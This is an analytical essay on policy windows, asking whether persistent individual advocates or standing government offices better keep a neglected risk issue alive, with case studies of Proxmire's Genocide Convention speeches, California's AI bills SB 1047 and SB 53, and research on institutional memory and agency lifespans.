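# Individual policy entrepreneurs and standing organizations as keepers of a risk issue

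## What does it mean to keep a risk issue alive between policy windows?

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political conditions line up to make change possible. John Kingdon introduced the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), his study of how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. Years can pass between windows, and in that time the public turns to other things, officials change jobs and proposals go out of date. Someone has to keep working on the issue and updating the proposals if they are to be ready when the next window opens.

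A keeper of a risk issue is any person, organization or network that keeps it alive between policy windows. A policy entrepreneur is a person who uses time, reputation or money to promote a proposal or an issue in the hope of policy change. A standing organization is a body with its own budget, staff and remit, such as a government office, a statutory committee or an institute, whose founders intend it to continue when its members change. For any danger that is serious but seldom in the news, it matters which of the two is better at keeping the issue alive. This has become a practical question for the risks of advanced AI, because many of the central advocates have left government, companies and research institutes since 2023.

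### Three streams

In his multiple streams framework, Kingdon treated identifying a problem, working out the options and choosing one as separate activities, or "streams", that can happen in any order, as the political scientists Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. He was arguing against a tidier picture of government, in which civil servants work out the options for a problem that leaders have identified, and leaders then pick the best one.

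The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to treat as problems. Officials have time for only a fraction of them and do not reliably choose the worst. A change in a statistic, complaints about an existing program or a disaster (a "focusing event") can draw their attention to one. Even a disaster may not keep their attention unless, in Kingdon's words, the problem was "already in the back of people's minds".

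In the policy stream, proposals circulate among specialists such as researchers, budget analysts, and congressional and interest group staff. One of them suggests an idea, others criticize it, and the version that survives is often smaller, costs less and offends fewer people. Kingdon called the work of making a proposal familiar to officials and experts "softening up". It includes lunches, circulated papers, testimony at hearings and draft bills. Cairney (2018) says in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that a proposal for major change needs years or decades.

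The politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, swings in the national mood and pressure from organized interests. These give people in power reasons to act or to leave things alone.

Joining the streams, which scholars call coupling, means persuading people in power, while they are paying attention, that a particular proposal answers the problem in front of them and is worth backing politically. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe policy entrepreneurs as helping with this work. The proposal has to exist beforehand because, as Kingdon wrote, once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". So advocates start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to.

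The American War on Poverty, for example, grew out of work that began under President Kennedy, according to LaRochelle (2023) in *A Mission Without Precedent*. On November 23, 1963, the day after Kennedy's assassination, the economist Walter Heller of the Council of Economic Advisers briefed Lyndon Johnson on the idea of a poverty program, and Johnson told him to "push ahead full tilt". By December 20 the council had a memo outlining federally funded action organized by local communities. Johnson signed the Economic Opportunity Act the following August. LaRochelle does not use Kingdon's terms, but they fit. Poverty was the problem, Heller's colleagues had a proposal under way, and the politics changed suddenly when a president who wanted to make the issue his own took office. Less than nine months is fast for a law that set up Head Start, the Job Corps and a new federal agency, and it would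 presumably have taken longer if the economists had started from nothing in November.

### How a window opens and closes

A window may open because a new problem appears, because people come to define an old one differently, or because the government or the public mood changes. According to the Commons Library summary of Kingdon, it closes when the problem seems fixed, when the crisis passes, when no single alternative emerges, or when a key person changes jobs. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney compares using a window to a space launch, which controllers will abort unless every condition is right. Engineers can have the rocket ready even though they can't control the weather.

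Some policy windows open on a known date. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics by Michael Howlett, which suggests that elections open more policy windows than anything else. Advocates can plan for an election in a way they can't for an accident.

Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports Thomas Birkland's finding that accidents and other focusing events do not automatically open a window. Much depends on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. Keepers therefore affect whether a shock opens a window at all, as well as what comes through it. Their work continues after the window opens. Signé describes a later version of the theory, by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, that separates an agenda window, in which a proposal gets onto the agenda, from a decision window, in which politicians adopt it or drop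 it. In a further revision, the agenda window yields only a commitment to do something, and coalition builders then have to bargain over the details.

It seems safest to treat the framework as a description of what has to be in place when a window opens, which leaves open who is best at keeping it there. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, but only 334 applied the theory in earnest. They also repeat an earlier complaint that people use the framework's terms without agreeing on what they mean. Kingdon studied one very large government, and in smaller settings a single person can sometimes work all three streams. One of Cairney's examples is the mayor of London, who both framed the road congestion charge and was the audience for it.

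### What happens to attention after the peak

The economist Anthony Downs described the other half of the problem in 1972, in an essay called "Up and Down with Ecology", whose main passages appear in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). Downs thought that public interest in most domestic problems follows a cycle with little relation to how bad the problem is. It has five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the condition already exists, often at its worst, and only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
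2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with great confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it away, and others are simply bored. Usually a newer issue is arriving at its own second stage.
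5. The issue enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

Not every problem goes through this cycle. Downs expected it where only a minority suffers from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. A catastrophe that has not happened yet does not quite fit the first condition, because nobody is suffering from it, but attention to it should, if anything, be harder to hold.

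The last stage differs from the first because government may have created new institutions and programs while interest was high. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. As a result, problems that have been through the cycle tend to get more attention and effort than problems the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that came out of Johnson's 1964 act. In 1972 it still existed, though with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. The example turned out to fit his claim less well than he supposed, because the agency outlived the public's interest by many years but was not permanent. As LaRochelle recounts, President Nixon tried and failed to abolish it in 1973, it became the Community Services Administration in 1974, and the Reagan administration closed it on September 30,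 1981.

One agency proves little either way, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) covers 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, classified as new bodies, replacements or abolitions. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas (defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), organizational activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs. But much of the later activity was replacement, and a new body can take over an old one's remit without taking on the people who understood it. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

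Peters and Hogwood also compared their counts with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve areas, and a decade later in another four. A new office may therefore open just as the public concern that led to it starts to decline. Their data cannot show how many offices survive, because they counted changes, and an office that ran for thirty years with little change would almost never appear in the counts after its founding.

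### Five things to keep

"Keeping an issue alive" involves at least five jobs, and one can lapse while the others are still done well.

Nobody can store public attention, and on Downs's account it will fade whoever is in charge. A keeper can hold the interest of a small circle of specialists and officials, and can maintain the means of winning the public back. Individuals are often good at winning the public back. Signé describes what Åsa Knaggård calls a problem broker, someone who uses persistence, credibility and access to policymakers to get a condition recognized as a public problem. An organization has less exciting tools, like an annual report or a regular hearing, but these happen on schedule even when nobody feels inspired.

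One person can carry deep technical knowledge of a hazard through several jobs. But a long series of measurements, a laboratory, and lawful access to confidential information all need a payroll and a legal standing. So does institutional memory, which is what an organization retains, in records, routines and staff, of past decisions and the reasons for them. A veteran remembers many of those reasons too, but other people can't consult the veteran's memory directly.

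Drafted proposals go out of date, though they seem the easiest thing to keep. Costs and other laws change, and officials who had come to accept the idea retire. One determined person can keep one proposal current, but keeping several costed alternatives, with legal text for each, takes staff. Even a popular idea can fail for lack of detail. Cairney gives the case of "prevention" policy in Britain, where support for intervening earlier in people's lives was high but the solution often proved too vague to put into operation. A country can borrow a finished proposal from abroad, but somebody at home still has to keep the issue alive. Most countries accepted the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, but few had the domestic conditions to adopt them, and Cairney reports that implementation has been highly uneven.

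Working relationships belong almost entirely to individuals. An official who takes a call from a colleague of ten years has no obligation to do the same for that colleague's successor. Organizations can hold the formal parts of a relationship, such as a seat on a committee, and Peters and Hogwood note that a government program often gives its clients a right to consultation. This formal access gets a newcomer into meetings but doesn't make anyone listen. Even a keeper who stays in place for decades can lose a relationship when the other person leaves.

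The public can trust either kind of keeper. That trust matters because policymakers never have enough information to settle a question and so, as Cairney and Zahariadis put it, they decide whom to trust. A person can earn trust by being visibly independent or by being right early, but cannot pass it on to a successor, and damage to that person's reputation may also discredit the issue. An organization can build a reputation that outlasts its staff, although some people will trust a government office exactly as much as they trust the government.

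### Where the two kinds of keeper overlap

The more of these five things one individual carries, the closer the issue comes to key-person dependence, meaning the work would largely stop if that person left. This can happen inside an organization too. An institute with thirty employees is still key-person dependent if its director holds all the contacts and donors give because of the director.

Policy entrepreneurs often work inside organizations, and sometimes they start them. Heller promoted the poverty program from a post at the Council of Economic Advisers. Sargent Shriver, who led the task force that planned the program, became the first director of the Office of Economic Opportunity, and the agency became closely identified with him. In 1966 Adam Clayton Powell, who chaired the House committee responsible for the program, called for Shriver's resignation because he thought "the greatest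 salesman in Washington" would be better used elsewhere. Powell also kept the agency's legislation from reaching the floor, and the agency spent part of the autumn committing money it did not yet have. LaRochelle finds Powell's motives difficult to explain, and Powell had political troubles of his own that year.

Scholars also blur the line between individuals and organizations. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because the companies draw attention to some problems over others, offer their products as solutions and pay for lobbying. The term reasonably describes what the companies do, but a comparison of individuals with organizations needs a separate word for the individuals. In a mixed case like Shriver's, it helps to ask what the person and the office could each still do without the other.

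The comparison then depends on which keeper is more likely to be present, competent and believed when the next window opens, a question that evidence can answer. A person is present if they still work on the issue and still have access to the people who decide. An office is present if it still has money, staff and the same remit; it can lose all three and still exist in name. Competence requires up-to-date knowledge and a proposal that fits the problem as it now looks. Officials and the public show that they believe a keeper by acting on what it tells them. A keeper that fails on any one of these will probably fail to use the window, however strong it is on the other two.

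The evidence probably makes individual policy entrepreneurs look better than they are. Researchers usually find them by starting from a reform and working back to whoever pushed for it, so they seldom study an advocate who waited twenty years for a window that never opened. Failed offices are easier to find because governments publish lists of them. Cases that start with a person's departure or an office's closure, and follow the issue afterward, are less prone to this bias.

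## Why might a persistent individual be the better keeper?

Kingdon thought individuals made a large difference. He judged policy entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of 23 case studies of American federal policy, and unimportant in only 3. He found these people in Congress, the bureaucracy, interest groups and universities, so no particular job explained their influence.

In Kingdon's account, successful policy entrepreneurs had a claim to be heard, because they were experts, spoke for a large group or held a decision-making post. They also had political connections or negotiating skill, and they were persistent, which he thought was probably the most important quality. Washington has many well-connected experts, but few will keep making the same case for ten years.

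Persistence matters because nobody knows when a policy window will open. Suppose, for illustration, that windows on some issue open at random, about once every ten years. An advocate who gives up after three years has a 26 percent chance of seeing one, compared with 85 percent for an advocate who keeps going for 19 years. An office that lasts 19 years has the same 85 percent chance, so the case for individuals has to be that a person will do work during the wait that an office won't.

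Most of that work is softening up, and Cairney notes that the people involved may need softening as much as the ideas do. Capano and Galanti (2020), in *From policy entrepreneurs to policy entrepreneurship*, point out that Kingdon gave entrepreneurs a second job, brokering, which means negotiating and recombining parts of proposals until enough people can accept the result. An independent advocate can suggest a compromise informally without clearing it with anyone, which an official who speaks for an office usually can't do.

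Kingdon thought that entrepreneurs alone can't bring about reform, but that without them the streams may never join.

### What later research added

In 2009 Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman reduced policy entrepreneurship to four elements: social acuity (reading people and situations well), defining problems, building teams and leading by example. In *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, Mintrom later gave a longer list of attributes, skills and strategies. The attributes are ambition, social acuity, credibility, sociability and tenacity. Mintrom thinks people can learn skills such as negotiating, but doubts that they can readily acquire the attributes. If he is right, an organization can't produce a policy entrepreneur through training alone.

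These lists are weak evidence about which keeper is better, though. Mintrom himself says that the skills would serve any professional well. A systematic review by Frisch-Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, which Capano and Galanti cite, found that entrepreneurial actions occur at every phase from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, and that even low-level bureaucrats take them. So some of the policy entrepreneurs in this literature work for standing organizations.

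A private advocate can argue for one view of a problem much more freely than an office that must look neutral. This is an advantage when there are several ways to understand the same problem, which Cairney calls ambiguity and distinguishes from uncertainty, a lack of knowledge. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but to reduce ambiguity somebody has to persuade policymakers to see the problem in one particular way. Tobacco campaigners did this by putting the evidence on smoking next to appeals about harm to children, and by calling smoking an epidemic.

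Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney says that in a smaller system, on an issue with little attention and a low budget, an entrepreneur can be "a bit more like Poseidon" and move the streams. So the same person might achieve much more in a state capital than in Congress.

*Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, Cambridge, 2024) compares three fast-burning crises with three creeping ones, and separates entrepreneurs who acted in advance from those who reacted. The creeping crises are the closer match for a risk that builds between policy windows. The study uses its six cases to generate hypotheses, so it can't show how often individuals succeed in either kind of crisis.

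One of its opening examples shows that the skills that let a person use a policy window work just as well for a mistaken cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate to argue that Saddam Hussein had firm links to Al-Qaeda and possessed weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, but neither the alliance nor the weapons turned out to exist.

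### William Proxmire and the Genocide Convention

The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948. Early attempts to ratify it failed in the US Senate because opponents feared for American sovereignty. On January 11, 1967, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin called the Senate's inaction a "national shame" and promised to speak about it day after day. The encyclopedia entry *William Proxmire* says that a Milwaukee lawyer, Bruno Bitker, had urged him to start.

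Over 19 years, Senator William Proxmire gave 3,211 different speeches urging the Senate to ratify the Genocide Convention, many of them to an empty chamber, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Promise of a World without Genocide*. Senators Jacob Javits and Claiborne Pell were his allies. Facing History's *International Law in the Age of Genocide* says that he underestimated both his colleagues' indifference and how easily extremist groups could spread the fear that patriotic Americans would stand trial for genocide.

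In January 1979 he thought the Senate was ready to approve the Genocide Convention. Atrocities in Cambodia and Uganda were in the news, and an NBC television series about the Holocaust had moved the country. He told a reporter that 50 to 60 senators were in favor, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Chances Seem Promising for Current Senate to Ratify Genocide Convention*. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate did not approve the convention for another seven years.

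Accounts differ on what finally opened the policy window for the treaty. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Behind the Headlines an Epitaph for the Holocaust Victims* credits President Reagan, who called for Senate action in September 1984, just before addressing the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith and two months before a presidential election. The Holocaust Museum credits a scandal the following year, when Reagan announced a visit to the Bitburg cemetery in Germany, which turned out to hold the graves of 49 Nazis. After the outcry, he gave the treaty his full support.

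The two accounts fit together reasonably well. Reagan's endorsement in 1984 was not enough. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Unit Expected to Approve Genocide Convention* reports that Senator Jesse Helms blocked ratification that autumn by threatening a filibuster (talking until the Senate runs out of time). Bitburg then made further delay embarrassing for the president, and on February 19, 1986, the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 11. Proxmire had arranged neither the endorsement nor the scandal, but he had been pressing for ratification for a very long time and made use of both, as Kingdon's surfer does with a wave.

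The Senate attached legal reservations that weakened the American commitment, and Proxmire reluctantly accepted them because he preferred a qualified ratification to none. Congress then had to pass a law to carry out the treaty, and named the law after him. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *US Ratifies Genocide Convention* dates formal ratification to November 1988, when Reagan signed.

Proxmire's persistence was partly an office routine. His staff had to produce a new speech for every day the Senate sat, according to a biographer quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Proxmire*. Mark Shields wrote many of them in the late 1960s, and summer interns later wrote others for the files. Jewish organizations also campaigned for the treaty throughout. Nobody can say how many of the 83 votes the speeches won, but over 19 years they must at least have made the treaty familiar to each new class of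 senators.

The case was also unusually easy for a lone keeper. The text of the convention had been fixed since 1948, and a treaty, unlike a bill, stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. Proxmire never had to redraft his proposal to keep up with changes in technology.

### Scott Wiener, SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, had to redraft his AI bill. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he traces his interest in AI to dinners and salons where people from AI laboratories and start-ups told him about safety risks and worried that the public was relying on the companies' voluntary promises. In 2023 he published an outline of the bill and texted it to investors and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it, but very few responded.

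Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and by his account there was little discussion for another three months. Then some prominent opponents of AI regulation attacked it online, and it became a national fight. He amended it heavily, partly to answer developers of open-source models. His experience suggests a limit to softening up, since people with a lot at stake may not engage until they think a proposal could become law.

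SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models keep the ability to switch them off and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold the developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

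Newsom then appointed a working group of experts to advise on what a law should contain. Before the group finished, Wiener put the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, into a new bill, SB 53. He said he would consider adding more when the experts reported. They published their final report in June 2025. In July, Wiener drew on their recommendations to expand the bill to require transparency from the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

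The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists further concessions made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed the requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue above which companies face the bill's fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

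| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers submit them to the attorney general | Large developers publish them and must follow them |
| Liability | Attorney general can hold developers liable for harm | No liability for catastrophic harm; civil penalties up to $1 million |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No such duty |
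| Outside audits | Mandatory | None |
| Oversight | A dedicated regulatory board | Incident reports go to the state Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protections | Protections, but not for contractors |
| CalCompute | Included | Included, starting with a consortium to plan it |

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as largely a transparency law. SB 53's whistleblower clause is stronger than it looks, because California's existing protections covered only reports of illegal acts, while the clause also covers reports of serious danger. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that several opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced. But Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", with no check on whether a company's safety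 measures work.

Saikat Chakrabarti, a rival for Congress, also criticized Wiener over the compromise, accusing him of working with AI companies to weaken the rules, New India Abroad reported. That seems unfair as an account of the whole process, since OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53. But SB 53 did drop most of what the companies had objected to in SB 1047.

### Sharing the credit for SB 53

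The expert report was probably the main reason Newsom signed the later bill after vetoing SB 1047. The group behind the report included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had opposed SB 1047, yet its recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies in the vetoed bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The report did not seriously discuss legal liability. Newsom could sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without appearing to reverse himself. In Kingdon's terms, Wiener kept the proposal alive, while the governor and his experts changed the politics around it.

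The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also backed SB 1047. On the day Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, they and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised to keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). A year later, Economic Security California Action described a multi-year campaign led jointly by Wiener and the sponsors (*Victory! Governor Signs SB 53*, 2025). Sponsors have a reason to play up their part, but the overlap in backers between the two bills supports their account.

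The staff's contribution is harder to judge. Wiener says "we" throughout the podcast and praises several fellow legislators by name, but he doesn't name anyone who worked for him.

New York offers a rough comparison that suggests other legislators could have carried the idea. By October 2025 its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, was waiting for the governor's signature with measures similar to SB 53. California also had other lawmakers who knew the subject. Wiener added a willingness to try again within months of a defeat that he calls "exceptionally painful" and that cost him supporters. Another legislator might have picked up the experts' report in 2025 but would have had to learn who objected to what, which Wiener already knew.

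### From Sacramento to Congress

In November 2026 San Francisco elected Wiener to the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi will vacate in January. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Hours after his victory he cited a report that the AI research nonprofit METR had published the day before. Many readers took the report as evidence that AI was now contributing meaningfully to its own improvement. Wiener already had proposals he could link to it, including a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch.

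SB 53's author gave up audits and a kill switch, among other demands, in California. The bill wrote that compromise into law, but he still wanted what he had originally asked for and pursued it in the next place where he might win it. A state agency could hardly have done that, because it has to administer the law as it stands.

On December 3, 2026, Wiener went further, asking Congress to act within its first 100 days, to cap the computing power used for AI research and training, and to block recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves) until strong safeguards exist, if they ever do (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, points out that he arrives as a freshman, though in a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate. Cairney's comparison also suggests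 caution about his chances, since he is leaving a legislature where he could slightly shift the conditions for policy change for one where he will mostly have to wait for an opportunity. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI if the Democrats create one.

### The advocates nobody studies

Proxmire and Wiener are well known because they won, so their cases reflect the literature's bias toward successful advocates. Kingdon's 15 out of 23 is the share of policy cases in which entrepreneurs mattered, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a persistent individual needs to know what share of persistent individuals eventually succeed. There seems to be no good count of that. In the invented example above, 15 of every 100 advocates who kept going for 19 years would never see a policy window, and others would see one and lose.

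Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" and campaigned for the Genocide Convention, also pressed for American ratification. He died in 1959, more than seven years before Proxmire's first speech. Lemkin was at least as persistent as Proxmire, but a study that started from the Senate's 1986 vote could easily leave him out.

Proxmire would have looked like a failure too in 1983. By then he had been speaking for 16 years, and the treaty's few supporters saw it as a lost cause, according to a tribute in the Congressional Record on GovInfo. He also used much the same method to warn against nuclear war, but those daily speeches are far less famous, and nobody credits them with winning a vote.

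Capano and Galanti raise a different objection, that the literature credits a "lonely heroic individual" with what many people did. They propose studying entrepreneurship as a pattern of action with four activities: framing problems, developing solutions, building coalitions, and seeking opportunities and attention. Any mix of people and organizations can share these activities. Capano and Galanti compared urban planning in Turin and Florence from the early 1990s to the 2010s. The two cities had similar economic and political changes but very different results. In one of them, many individuals and organizations together carried out all four activities, whatever their formal roles.

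SB 53 fits this description well. People from AI laboratories first framed the problem for Wiener, the working group developed much of the solution, the sponsors helped build the coalition, and Wiener looked for a political opportunity to act.

Capano and Galanti also warn against counting political leaders as ordinary entrepreneurs, because leaders have authority and access that others lack. This matters for both cases here. Proxmire could take the Senate floor whenever it met and Wiener could introduce a bill, but an equally stubborn person without public office could have done neither.

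Mintrom concedes most of this. He writes that no individual could do such work alone, and he describes how a tight-knit team of experienced legislators and outsiders with grassroots connections brought school choice to Minnesota. He would even call an organization a policy entrepreneur if it consistently trains staff who promote new policies. But he maintains that individuals often start such efforts.

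Defenders of the individual can also argue that evidence of many people sharing the work doesn't show it would have continued without any particular one of them. A coalition can have every skill on Mintrom's list and still drift apart after a defeat if nobody in it cares more about that issue than about the next one. This seems right to me as an explanation of why teams stay together, but the success stories can't confirm it. Studies that measure what is lost when a person leaves are a better test.

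Even a determined person needs a position from which to pursue an issue. Proxmire had to win reelection in 1970, 1976 and 1982 to still be in the Senate for the vote. Wiener's move to Washington will take him out of the California legislature in January 2027, the month SB 53's annual reviews begin. From then on, civil servants at the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions of covered models and companies need updating.

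## Why might a standing office be the better keeper, and how long do offices last?

The case for standing offices is mostly that they make keeping an issue somebody's job. The California civil servants who will review SB 53's definitions every year don't have to care about AI risk as much as Scott Wiener does, because the law assigns them the task and the state pays them to do it. If one of them resigns, the department has to find somebody else.

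The first advantage of a standing office is money. Its own line in the government's budget pays people to work on a danger even in years when few outsiders are thinking about it. An advocate without a budget line needs a donor or another job. In the United States, Congress renews most such lines annually, so the protection is only partial, but an opponent still has to make some effort to remove one.

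A legal duty to report gives the staff a deadline. To write the report, they have to collect new figures and ask other departments, whose officials learn to expect the question, why last year's promises have slipped. If the law also requires ministers to reply, someone senior has to at least sign the answer. The same proposals come up year after year, which helps get people used to them even if nobody in the office is especially persistent.

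Staff in an office also overlap, so somebody who joins this year will probably work with a colleague who remembers the last failed bill and knows who objected to it. This works as long as people leave at different times. A manager in New Zealand's justice system told Corbett, Grube and colleagues, in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, that solid processes could outlive particular people "so long as everybody doesn't change at once".

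An office's records hold information that no one there remembers, such as old costings and legal advice. The office also gives outsiders a fixed contact, so a scientist with a worrying result or a company that has just had an accident can reach it without knowing anyone who works there.

### Career officials and the agenda

Kingdon found similar strengths in the career officials of the US federal government. They outlast the political appointees above them, know their programs well, and have long-standing relationships with interest groups and Congress. But he also found that they shape the policy options much more than the agenda, because presidents and their appointees mostly decide which subjects get attention. Career officials also carry out laws after they pass. An official with a new idea usually has to wait for an appointee who wants to adopt it.

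An office can have an excellent proposal but no way to make people in power look at it, and its staff can't campaign for it as Wiener did.

Institutions also affect who can act as a policy entrepreneur. In Norway, an advocate generally needs to be close to the cabinet, especially on a sensitive issue. American advocates have more places to start. School choice campaigners, for example, won local changes without first persuading the federal government. In France, academic experts on a policy often work in or around state-sponsored research bodies, while American experts are more scattered. Past policies also give people authority, as in Turkey, where two decades of market reforms gave a World Bank vice president the standing to push through more of them in the early 2000s.

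An office can also help someone less eminent get a hearing. A climate scientist who chairs a statutory committee will be heard in parliament, where the same scientist might not be heard as a private citizen. Closing the committee therefore removes an advocate for the issue as well as an archive.

### What offices remember

According to a summary by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, the public management scholar Christopher Pollitt said that an organization stores its memory in the knowledge of its current staff, its filing systems, its standard procedures, and the norms and values of its culture. In *Institutional Amnesia* (2000), he observed that many public institutions seem to be losing their memories even though information technology lets governments store more than ever. He blamed rapid staff rotation, repeated reorganization, computer systems that prevent proper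 archiving, management fads, and a habit of rewarding management skills above everything else.

Corbett and colleagues think that better filing won't solve this. They distinguish static memory, which is kept in documents, from dynamic memory, which is the stories people tell each other about what happened and why. Their evidence comes from 40 interviews about four policies in Britain, New Zealand and Australia. In Tasmania, for example, officials wrote a plan against family violence in eight weeks, and people who joined later learned about it from colleagues as well as from the minutes.

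In one of the British cases, the memory of a policy ended up outside government. In 2006 the Labour government announced plans to make all new homes zero carbon by 2016. The Zero Carbon Hub, funded jointly by government and industry, worked out the technical details, but a Conservative government dropped the policy in 2015. Some money went to keeping the Hub's publications online. Its former director started a company with the same technical and project directors, which carried on much of the work. A former senior civil servant told the researchers that ambitious officials learn a subject and quickly move on because that is how they get promoted.

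Who remembers past policy matters more for a dangerous technology than for home insulation, because the people with the longest memories may work for the companies that the government is trying to regulate. When the Australian state of Victoria ordered smart electricity meters for every home and business, it left the installation to the electricity distributors. A consumer advocate told the researchers that the industry, not the government or the regulator, had all the expertise. A former British housing minister recalled that lobbyists seek out every new minister immediately. If an office's staff no longer know why an earlier government rejected a proposal, industry lobbyists will offer their own explanation.

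Some offices forget faster than others. Katsonis's *Why government agencies forget* summarizes a study by Alastair Stark of four public inquiries and what governments did with their lessons. The inquiries dealt with floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Victoria and the SARS outbreak in Ontario, and the study included 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public sector leaders. Central agencies, those closest to the head of government, lost memory fastest because they attract ambitious people who soon move on. Departments with a single policy area did somewhat better, partly because outside groups kept reminding them. Expert agencies did best. Their specialists stayed to develop their expertise, and the agencies considered remembering part of their job.

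The place with the best access to decisions also seems to have the worst memory, which is a problem for anyone designing an office to keep a risk issue. Independent oversight may help. In Victoria, a monitor checked whether the government was carrying out the bushfire commission's recommendations. But Stark also found that some forgetting was deliberate, which an archive cannot prevent. In *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, a book about Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026) conclude that these countries' bureaucracies cannot always recall or use what they once knew.

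A long memory also has drawbacks. In *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, Stark (2024) asks how much amnesia is enough, since some forgetting can be good for an institution. A Tasmanian official gave Corbett and colleagues a plausible reason, warning against rejecting an idea just because it failed ten years ago. Someone who remembers the failure too well might miss the policy window in which the idea could work.

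### How long do offices last?

All of this assumes that the office survives. Downs expected institutions founded at a peak of public interest to persist, and for a long time most political scientists agreed. The main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, only 27 had disappeared by 1973.

A generation later, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found something very different. Of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997, which is 59 percent, although his text gives 62. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the government's directory, which lists abolished agencies in an appendix.

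Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half were gone within 12 years. Most of the others lasted a long time, and 16 still existed in 2007.

| Study | Agencies followed | Ended | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 27 by 1973 (15 percent) | The agency no longer keeps its own boundaries |
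| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 by the end of 1997 (59 percent) | Closure, or a change of name, location and function together |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | 47 by 2007 (75 percent) | Closure, merger or split |

Kaufman and Lewis disagree mainly because they sampled differently. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists, so he could not count its closure. Any agency on the 1923 list had already survived its early years, and the New Deal figures suggest that the risk of closing is high in those years. His agencies also came only from the executive departments and often performed core functions that every government needs. Kaufman admitted that his selection was heavily biased toward continuity.

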